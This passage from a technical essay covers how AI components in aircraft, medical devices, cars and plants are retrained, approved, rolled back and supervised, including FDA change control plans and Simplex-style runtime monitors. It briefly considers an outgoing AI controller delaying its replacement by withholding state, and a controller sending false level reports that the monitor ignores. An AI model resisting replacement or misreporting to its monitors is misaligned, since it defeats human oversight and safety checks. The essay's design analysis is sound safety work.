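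The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation (2025). Technicians could reload the old software on newer aircraft within a few hours, between flights, but older aircraft needed different hardware. IndiGo had dealt with nearly all of its roughly 200 affected aircraft by the next morning, while Avianca suspended ticket sales until 8 December. American Airlines first counted about 340 affected aircraft, then reduced the number to 209 after Airbus clarified the details. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a matching order for American aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft it covers might need the work, which would take three hours of labour and cost $255 per aircraft, excluding parts.

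Airlines also had to identify the correct software version. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reversed the two, naming L104 as the version to install. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, pointed out that the directive required airlines to "replace or modify" the computer, not to install software, and wondered whether the hardware differed too.

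EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which superseded the emergency directive in July 2026, is more precise. It lists two forms each of L104 and L103+, one that accepts software by data loading and one that does not. Each form has its own part number, but the numbers for L104 and L103+ differ only in the last digit, so they are easy to confuse.

The July directive keeps the ban on L104 but accepts later ELACs that Airbus's approved instructions make eligible, so airlines need not stay on L103+ indefinitely. It gave them seven days to amend the flight manual, because a change of version can also affect the instructions pilots rely on. This time EASA consulted for two weeks in April before issuing the directive.

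| Power | Who held it in the A320 rollback |
|---|---|
| Propose the change | Airbus, through its alert to airlines |
| Analyse its impact | Airbus, which carried out the technical assessment; EASA judged whether the risk justified an order |
| Approve it | EASA, and the FAA for American aircraft |
| Carry it out | The airlines and their maintenance organisations |
| Verify the result | The maintenance staff who checked the installation and released the aircraft |
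| Withdraw the component | EASA and the FAA for the whole fleet; JetBlue for the single computer it had replaced earlier |

The ELACs had none of these powers. They produced a fault message, and the flight recorder supplied data, which corresponds to degree 0 of self-managed handover. The switch between computers in flight was automatic, but such a switch only determines which installed computer is in control, not which software version the fleet may use.

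Thales makes the ELAC but said that the software in question was not its responsibility (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). The directive names Airbus as the holder of the design approval. Naming one company in this way would be useful for AI components, which may combine one company's network with another's training data and a third's computer. An airline should not have to find out which of them caused a fault before it can get the component replaced.

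EASA also acted before the cause was proven. Even in July 2026, it described the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" in the incident. Aviation law allows this by letting the regulator act on a potential unsafe condition. If a regulator had to explain a failure before withdrawing a component, it might never be able to withdraw a neural network, because engineers often cannot say why a network gave a particular wrong answer.

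The rollback was fast once it began, but affected aircraft kept flying for the 29 days between the incident and the directive. The rollback also depended on a usable older version. L104 was meant as an improvement, as AeroMorning noted, so returning to L103+ meant giving up that improvement.

### An airline can decline an approved update

Approval allows an airline to install a new version but does not normally require it to. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that U.S. airlines have for years avoided the latest flight management software for the 737 Max because of its glitches and have kept a version nearly a decade old.

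One of the bugs can occur when pilots abandon a landing approach. It first appeared in service at WestJet in November 2024. The FAA reviewed it in October 2026 and found no safety risk, because the pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. The airlines and the FAA can both be right, because the FAA has to decide whether a fault is unsafe, while an airline may reasonably refuse software that is safe but gives its crews extra work.

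The airline's refusal is a useful check on the manufacturer. If a retrained model did worse at one airport than its predecessor, an airline that flew there every day might notice before the manufacturer did. But an airline can refuse only while the old version remains usable. The Max 7 and Max 10 rely on the latest software versions, so an airline that buys one of them cannot simply keep using its old version. Refusal also leaves several versions in service at once, and the manufacturer has to support and monitor all of them.

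### Is a retrained model a major change?

EASA's guidance on machine learning includes a worked example of a visual landing guidance system. Suppose such a system uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images, and its maker retrains the network because it performs badly on snow. The retraining changes the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, but not the program that runs the network.

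Under Part 21, replacing an AI component changes the approved design, so the manufacturer has to classify the change as major or minor. EASA's general guidance on software treats a change to the executable code of level A or B software as major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range the developer has already verified. For level C software, a code change is major only if it is extensive, for example when the developer re-engineers the program for a new processor.

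DO-178C recognises data that influences a program's behaviour without altering its executable code, and lets developers manage it as a separate item. A manufacturer could argue that weights are only parameters of this kind. But the exception for verified ranges hardly fits a neural network, because engineers test the network as a whole, with one particular set of weights, and do not establish that every other combination within some range would be safe.

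At level C the argument is harder to dismiss, because the guidance is looser and refers to code. The answer then depends on Part 21's general test of whether the retraining has an appreciable effect on reliability or on anything else that affects airworthiness. The negative flips that Sheng and Lu found in language models are a reason to presume such an effect until tests show that the network still finds dry runways as well as before. A manufacturer that retrains to fix one narrow fault, and finds no new errors in a large and relevant set of tests, would have a fair case for calling the change minor. Its own design organisation might then be able to approve it.

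### Learning in service: the EASA and FAA documents

None of the main aviation documents on AI yet offers a settled way to approve a model that keeps learning in an aircraft, though some go further than others.

EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works with them. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Its AI roadmap explains that it already applies its concept papers through special conditions, so the paper can still have legal effect on a particular project. The guidance assumes offline learning, with the model frozen at approval, so a retrained model is a new version that goes through the ordinary process for design changes.

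The concept paper assigns monitoring to the applicant, which for an aircraft system is normally the company that wants the design approved. The applicant has to decide which data to record in service, set thresholds and check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. The airline has to supply much of that data. The power to withdraw an AI component stays with the parties that already hold it. Pilots can switch a system off where its design and their procedures allow it, and an airline can take an aircraft out of service. The airline may keep flying with the AI component switched off only if the aircraft's approved list of equipment that may be inoperative allows it. EASA can withdraw the model from the whole fleet by directive.

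In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage drifting data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper adds that an AI tool an approved organisation uses in its own work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This rule would seem to cover an outgoing model that tests its successor, as in a degree 3 handover. Its test results could count only if people checked them independently or if the organisation had first qualified the model as a test tool.

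EASA is proposing the rules in two stages. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes its scope as data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2, including supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised and unsupervised learning are training methods, and including them does not settle whether a system may keep learning in service. The AI Act provides for systems that do, and requires their developers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. For aircraft, however, that requirement takes effect through aviation rules, which EASA is still writing.

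A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to each area of aviation regulation. Until then, Part 21 has no special class for retrained models. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and Level 3 AI, or advanced automation. A developer can train a reinforcement learning controller in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so it need not keep learning in service. With Level 3 AI, the human user may be remote or absent during the operation, so there may be no pilot to switch off a faulty component. Someone on the ground needs a dependable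 way to switch it off, or the aircraft needs an automatic fallback.

EASA's levels describe how much a person takes part while the system operates, so Level 3 does not give a component any control over its own replacement. People could still design, approve and install every software change on an aircraft that flies itself with nobody on board.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. A regulator can assess learned AI one version at a time, but the assurance of learning AI has to continue while it is in service. The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, so the FAA's existing rules still govern a retrained model's approval, fault reporting and withdrawal.

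A defender of AI that keeps learning could argue that existing law does not strictly require fixed weights. The approved design could be the learning procedure itself, with firm limits on what it may change. The weights would then be part of the system's changing state, like the fuel reading. This argument is reasonable for a small controller that adjusts a few values within tested limits. It is much harder to support for a large neural network, because the evidence would have to cover every model the procedure could produce, not only the one engineers tested.

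### ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft

The industry standard meant to fill the gap between DO-178C and machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee has worked on it since 2019. In August 2025, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

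The 2025 draft covers only offline supervised learning and excludes models that adapt in service. The strictest level it covers is C. It would not cover a neural network that took over the ELAC's work, because a fault that might overload the aircraft's structure belongs in a stricter level. It would cover the runway detector only if a failure had no worse than a major effect, for instance because the pilots had other reliable ways to find the runway.

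SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified", possibly with open problem reports, or incorrect and not qualified. A retrained model would therefore need its own qualification. This fits the ordinary process for design changes but does not determine who approves the new model. The first components to use their standard will be at level C or below, where EASA's guidance on classifying software changes gives the manufacturer the most freedom to classify retraining as a minor change and approve it itself.

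The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue of the standard. EUROCAE expects a preparatory report in June 2027 on what the standard lacks for that purpose.

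## Approval given in advance for a limited set of changes

An aircraft manufacturer can approve its own minor changes because a regulator has inspected its procedures. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, goes further for learned components. A device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make and describes how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, including some that would normally need one.

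### Change control and end of support for medical software

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a relevant standard is not automatically a legal requirement everywhere, but manufacturers commonly follow this one to show regulators that their work is sound. The standard grades software by the harm a failure could contribute to, as class A (no injury), class B (non-serious injury) or class C (serious injury or death).

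Changes to released software follow much the same steps as under IEC 61508, including an impact analysis, an approved change request, repetition of earlier work, and a record of the change. The manufacturer also has to tell users and regulators about problems in released software, the possible consequences of continuing to use it unchanged, and how to get a fix.

IEC 62304 leaves these decisions to the manufacturer and does not require outside approval. Under United States medical device law, however, a manufacturer generally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

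IEC 62304 has no separate process for retiring software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, partly addresses retirement in its cybersecurity guidance on older devices. Under that guidance, the manufacturer should announce in advance when support will end, and a hospital that keeps the device after that date takes on most of the responsibility for its security. Retraining also ends when support does, so a learned component may lose accuracy as patients and scanners change. The manufacturer usually can't make the hospital switch off the model unless it runs on the manufacturer's own servers.

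### Why a new application for every update can harm patients

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European device law, describes how a static model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change. An update could correct this, but it may trigger a new assessment, and the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to leave the model as it is.

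Suppose a group of hospitals sees 1,000 patients a year with a certain cancer. Its current model finds 88% of the cancers, and a retrained version would find 93%. If approval takes six months, the current model will miss about 25 cancers that the retrained one would have found. These numbers are invented, and good data on the harm caused by delay are hard to find. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that regulatory bottlenecks "could" hold back improvements, but this is a prediction. FDA's database of adverse events can't settle the question because, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS*, a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

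A second argument for advance approval would hold even if regulators worked instantly. A manufacturer that has spent a year on a new model has a strong reason to argue that its test results are good enough. If it sets the pass mark before training the model, it doesn't yet know which mark would suit it. Advance approval can therefore be stricter than case-by-case approval, provided nobody can change the pass mark later.

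### The three parts of a plan

The US Congress added predetermined change control plans to device law in December 2022. A change that follows an approved plan needs no supplementary application if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA explains what it expects for AI in non-binding guidance. The details below come from the first final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). FDA (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 and kept its three parts.

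The first part is a description of modifications, in which the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance it expects from each. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the model, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every site will get the same updates.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the criteria for passing the tests. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device, because a model compared only with the previous version could lose a little accuracy at every update and still pass each time. The protocol also covers what users need to know about a new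 version, such as the new cut-off that the tuberculosis program Lunit INSIGHT CXR needed after its update.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all the changes together. Unlike the impact analysis in a gas plant, this assessment takes place before the new model exists.

FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. It can ask for revisions, and if the problems remain, it may authorise the device without the plan. A manufacturer generally needs a new application to change an authorised plan, so it usually cannot lower the pass mark on its own after a disappointing test.

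### What a plan can and cannot cover

FDA considers three kinds of change suitable: better measured performance, new sources of the same type of input, and some changes in use, such as authorisation for a particular group of patients within the population already covered. The device has to keep its intended use. FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices, five of which appear here:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
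|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion analyser | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software recommending ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
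| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Significantly better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Checker for misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs as well |

The intensive-care alarm needs a new application even though its model improved. Retraining unexpectedly enabled it to predict future events, but the plan contained no test for that ability. The ventilator change was on the list, but the manufacturer could not use the planned reference standard, the method for determining the right answer, so its results no longer counted under the plan.

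If a new version fails its preset criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted files. This exception is reasonable but needs watching, because a company that wants to release a model will look hard for such a cause. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Choosing not to make a planned change is not a violation.

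Hospitals are in a weaker position than the airlines that refused Boeing's software. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can opt out of an update and whether there will be a rollback plan, but only in example questions in an appendix. A hospital that wants the right to opt out or roll back should put it in the purchase contract.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs the updates automatically. It recognises that these plans are more complex, suggests firm limits on what an automatic update may change, and recommends that manufacturers discuss the idea with its reviewers before applying. Updates may happen once a year or less often, or continuously as the device adapts to new data during use. The guidance therefore allows more scope than the aviation documents for models that keep learning in service.

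China is stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, its regulator, the NMPA, requires the model to stay locked while the device is in use. A new algorithm normally needs another NMPA review, but a model retrained on new data needs one only if its performance shows a statistically significant difference from that of the registered version.

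An American plan may also allow different updates at different sites, if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. Two hospitals could then own the same product but run different models, so a good test result at one would be little evidence of how well the other's works. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a review of the guiding principles for such plans, treats version control and traceability as necessary for accountability, and the FDA wants the labelling to describe the version each user has. Site-specific models are also harder to test, because a small hospital may have too few patients with the relevant disease.

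### Worked example: a pass mark for sensitivity

Suppose a plan covers retraining of a model that looks for a disease on scans. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model correctly flags. The manufacturer may release a new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is at least 0.90. A common approximation for that lower bound is

$$L = \hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

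where $\hat{p}$ is the sensitivity observed in the test and $n$ is the number of test patients who have the disease.

| Patients with the disease | Found by the model | Observed sensitivity | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 372 | 0.93 | 0.905 | Release |
| 200 | 186 | 0.93 | 0.895 | No release |

The model found 93% of cases in both tests, but 200 patients with the disease are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 90%. To rule that out at an observed sensitivity of 93%, the manufacturer needs about 278 such patients. If 5% of the people scanned have the disease, a test that includes 400 patients with it requires about 8,000 scans.

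The manufacturer proposes the threshold and the test set, and FDA decides whether to accept them as part of the plan. Neither the old model nor the new one is involved in the choice. The plan should also name the formula for the lower bound. Another standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a lower bound of about 0.901 for the test with 400 patients, which barely passes. If the result were slightly lower, it could pass under one formula and fail under the other, and a manufacturer allowed to choose the formula after the test could pick the one that passes.

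Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.90 should pass about one time in 40. If the manufacturer tests 20 such models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Adding patients to a failed test until the model passes also raises the risk of a false pass. FDA therefore asks what will stop developers from learning too much about test data they reuse.

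A small test set puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage in this example, but it can help the manufacturer under the Chinese rule for retrained models. With few patients, even a real difference from the registered version may not be statistically significant.

### Fibresolve, and how many devices have plans

IMVARIA has updated its Fibresolve device under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, on CT scans. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when that information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients.

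Version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The test also had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure compared with version 1. Version 2 passed, with a sensitivity of 44.6% against version 1's 41.0% and a specificity of 88.0% against 86.6%. These differences were too small to show that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on ten patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 was correct on eight of them and version 1 on the other two, so the update introduced two negative flips.

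The preset limits worked as intended, but they were loose enough that a version that was truly a few points worse could also have passed. The test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, and the company had already used them to test version 1. Using the same patients allows a clean comparison between versions, but it does not show whether version 2 suits today's patients, and keeping up with a changing population is one of the main reasons for having a plan.

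Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues see a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One possible barrier is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. Foreseeing changes is difficult for innovative devices, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

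Use of these plans is growing in radiology, where the FDA had cleared 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them in 2025. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The plans themselves may contain these details, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, but hospitals can't check limits that aren't disclosed to them.

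### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also exempts some planned changes, though less clearly. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider, usually the manufacturer, did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

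*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. It also finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which applies to medical AI as well. A planned update could therefore be exempt under one law and still need a new assessment under the other. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU law yet has an equivalent of the American plan, but a proposed reform of the device regulation would introduce one.

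Under the Act, an independent certification body normally assesses a medical device that contains AI. For an AI safety component in the gas supply, which might include the leak detector, the provider can do the assessment itself. The company then decides which future changes to exempt and approves its own list, so it has considerably more freedom than an American device manufacturer has under a plan.

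People keep the power to intervene after the assessment. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override their output and stop them safely. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An organisation using the system must suspend its use if the system may pose a risk. These powers matter in practice. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States were linked to 182 recall events. However, Article 14 concerns systems in use and does not require a person to approve each planned update.

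The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed applying them once technical standards are available, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The rules do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026 on either timetable. The original date for the gas supply has passed, so a plant owner needs to check whether the delay has taken effect.

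### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

Cars, like aircraft, have their own approval law, which the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly affect only indirectly. UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software updates entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. The approval authority first audits the manufacturer's update management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each later update, the manufacturer assesses whether the update could affect anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it could, the manufacturer must return to the authority. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update.

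The authority approves the manufacturer's method of classifying changes, whereas the FDA approves particular changes and the tests for them. The authority's approach resembles EASA's reliance on a design organisation's procedures and has the same weak point, which is that a company may misclassify a change. The regulation sets no accuracy threshold for learned components.

The rules on installation are more specific. The manufacturer has to inform the vehicle's user about the update and make sure the vehicle has enough power to complete it. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules do not help if a retrained pedestrian detector installs correctly but misses more pedestrians than the previous version did. Someone has to notice the problem, and then the manufacturer or the authority has to act.

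### Does a plan already let software replace software?

A sceptic could say that advance approval gives up the oversight it was meant to protect. The regulator approves a procedure, and a computer then follows it to replace one model with another that no one has examined.

Afdideh and colleagues have built much of such a procedure in AEGIS, an experimental pipeline that retrains a model on each new batch of data and tests it on a fixed set of patients. AEGIS then automatically issues one of four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians for review, or reject. A separate alarm indicates whether the model already in use is at risk.

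In one trial, AEGIS assessed models that used hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It approved the first model, which had a sensitivity of 0.723, and the next five. When records from another hospital contaminated the training data, sensitivity fell to 0.702. This was above the minimum of 0.66, but the drop from the first model exceeded the permitted 0.015, so AEGIS sent the new model to clinicians. After the researchers corrupted a batch of 25,000 records, sensitivity fell to 0.428, and AEGIS rejected that model and raised an alarm.

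Between those two rounds, AEGIS approved a model with a sensitivity of 0.697, slightly lower than that of the model it had just sent for review. A person comparing the two results would probably have asked why. The thresholds were only illustrative and no patient was at risk, but if a manufacturer let such decisions trigger installation automatically, nobody would be in a position to ask that question.

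Defenders of advance approval can reply that people still make the important decisions, but make them earlier, when they choose the permitted changes, the test data and the pass mark. Similarly, an engineer who sets the pressure at which a relief valve opens keeps authority over the plant even though the valve opens by itself. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for any bad release from its pipeline. The pipeline is also separate from the outgoing model, which supplies at most data about its own performance, so an automatic update of this kind is not a self-managed handover.

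This reply is convincing for a narrow plan, such as retraining one model for the same task with fresh test data each time. It is weaker for broader plans or more frequent updates. A relief valve responds directly to the pressure that makes the plant dangerous, while a pipeline relies on test data that may be out of date. AEGIS, for example, checks whether the incoming data have changed, but not whether the same data now indicate a different outcome. If a new treatment changed which laboratory results signal sepsis, the pipeline could go on approving models that pass an outdated test. Holding the manufacturer answerable afterwards would not help patients whose sepsis those models had already missed, so someone at the manufacturer also needs the authority and the technical means to stop the pipeline.

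## Automatic switching decided by a verified monitor

The authority to stop a bad model is useful only if someone has time to use it. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on such systems, describes the incident.

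The system that saved the pilot is a runtime monitor, a simple, separately verified part that watches a complex component and can take control from it. In this case the complex component was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

As with approval in advance, people make the judgement beforehand, when they have time to calculate how low an aircraft can dive before a pull-up comes too late. The monitor only applies their answer, many times a second, so the case for letting it decide does not depend on software having better judgement than people. Asking a person to approve the switch would add a delay and another way to fail, because someone who knows exactly what to do may still be unable to act, like the instructor who could not reach the controls.

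A monitor also avoids the main difficulty in approving a neural network, which is that no set of tests covers every input. The evidence for the monitor does not depend on the network behaving well, so it still holds if the network has an undiscovered fault.

### Simplex began as a way to upgrade running software

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) because people in factories were afraid to change their control software. In their example, a process improvement worked on a pilot plant but never reached the factory, because the last attempt to modify the control program had shut the process down and the technician who wrote the program had left.

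Engineers usually protected against computer failure by running the same software on several computers and using the majority's output, but this made upgrades even harder. If they upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted the new version, however good it was. If they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version could bring down the whole system. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

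In its basic form, Simplex uses two controllers. The new controller normally runs the plant and may perform better, but nobody has verified it. The safety controller is simple and well understood, and only has to keep the plant out of danger. A monitor tracks the plant's physical state and determines which controller is in control. All of the new controller's communication with the rest of the system goes through the safety controller, so the new controller cannot stay in control after the monitor switches to the safety controller.

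Simplex replaces a controller in stages. The system starts the new controller and gives it live data, but only monitors its output. Once that output has settled, the system turns the old controller off and the new one on, and can then delete the old one. The new controller may need the plant's state, which it can get from the old controller or read from the plant's own sensors. If the old controller is an AI component, the sensors are the better source, because the old controller then cannot delay its replacement by withholding information.

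At demonstrations, audience members rewrote the software balancing an inverted pendulum while it ran, and could insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

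A later paper by Sha, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding or changing any items, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

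It is often impossible to check whether a command to a physical plant is correct, so Sha proposes checking whether the plant could still recover after carrying it out. The method rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows all others. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. It has sophisticated normal flight control software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

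### Recoverable states and the switching rule

Staying within the safety limits is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver or computer can now prevent the crash. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest possible braking, the car can stop in time only if

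$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

Engineers have to work out a similar set of recoverable states for each plant, meaning those from which the safety controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. At every check, the monitor works out which states the plant could reach before the next check. It switches to the safety controller if any of them might be unrecoverable. Islam, Murthy and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use this rule and prove in advance which states are recoverable. In symbols, the monitor switches if

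$$\text{Reach}(x, T) \not\subseteq R$$

where $x$ is the current state, $T$ the time between checks, $\text{Reach}(x, T)$ the set of states the plant could reach in that time, and $R$ the set of recoverable states.

### Worked example: a tank that must not overflow

Suppose an AI controller fills a tank that overflows at 100 cm. The level rises by at most 2 cm per second, and the monitor checks it once a second. The safety controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes 3 seconds.

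The level can rise by another 6 cm while the valve closes, so the valve has to start closing by 94 cm. Between one check and the next, the AI controller can add 2 cm. The monitor must therefore take over by 92 cm. For a tank of height $H$, a maximum rise of $r$ per second, a time $T$ between checks and a closing time $c$, the takeover level is

$$H - r(T + c) = 100 - 2(1 + 3) = 92$$

If the monitor waited until the level reached 94 cm, it could measure 93.9 cm and do nothing. A second later the level could be 95.9 cm, and it could reach 101.9 cm by the time the valve closed.

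The calculation uses no information from the AI controller. Even if the controller reports a level of 60 cm, or reports that it is about to close the valve, the monitor will still take over when its own sensor reads 92 cm. If that sensor can read 1 cm too low, the takeover level has to drop to 91 cm. Checking ten times a second would raise the takeover level from 92 cm to only 93.8 cm, while a valve that closed in 1 second would raise it to 96 cm. Operators who want to use more of the tank should therefore buy a faster valve before buying a faster computer.

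### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM International describes it in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft. The standard covers any "complex function" that lacks the usual development evidence, including a neural network. A safety monitor tracks the function or the aircraft, and a switch can pass control to a recovery function. Another component checks the incoming data first so the monitor does not act on an impossible sensor reading.

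F3269 distinguishes the threshold at which the monitor intervenes from the limit that the aircraft must never cross. In the tank, the threshold is 92 cm and the limit is 100 cm. The recovery function is in control between these two levels. If the level passes 100 cm, the runtime assurance system itself has failed.

The designer also has to establish where the protection works. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF}$ the set in which a recovery function can deal with it, the system covers only the overlap:

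$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M$$

For example, a drone's monitor may detect a fault over a lake, but if the only recovery function is an emergency landing, the lake is outside the coverage and the drone is not allowed to fly there under this protection.

According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group, the monitor and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. For an AI component whose failure could be catastrophic, that is level A. An FAA software specialist contributed one of the group's examples, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot. This goes much further than the draft of ED-324, which excludes such models. But the autopilot is an illustration in an appendix, and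 a regulator would still have to accept such a design for a particular aircraft.

Industrial plants can divide responsibilities similarly. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) propose giving the monitor the safety integrity level originally assigned to the AI component, so that the AI component can count as not safety-related. Analysts must first show that no shared fault can disable both and that a failure of one cannot spread to the other. This would largely avoid the dispute over how IEC 61508-3 rates AI and dynamic reconfiguration, because the AI component would no longer perform the safety function.

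### Systems that reconfigure themselves

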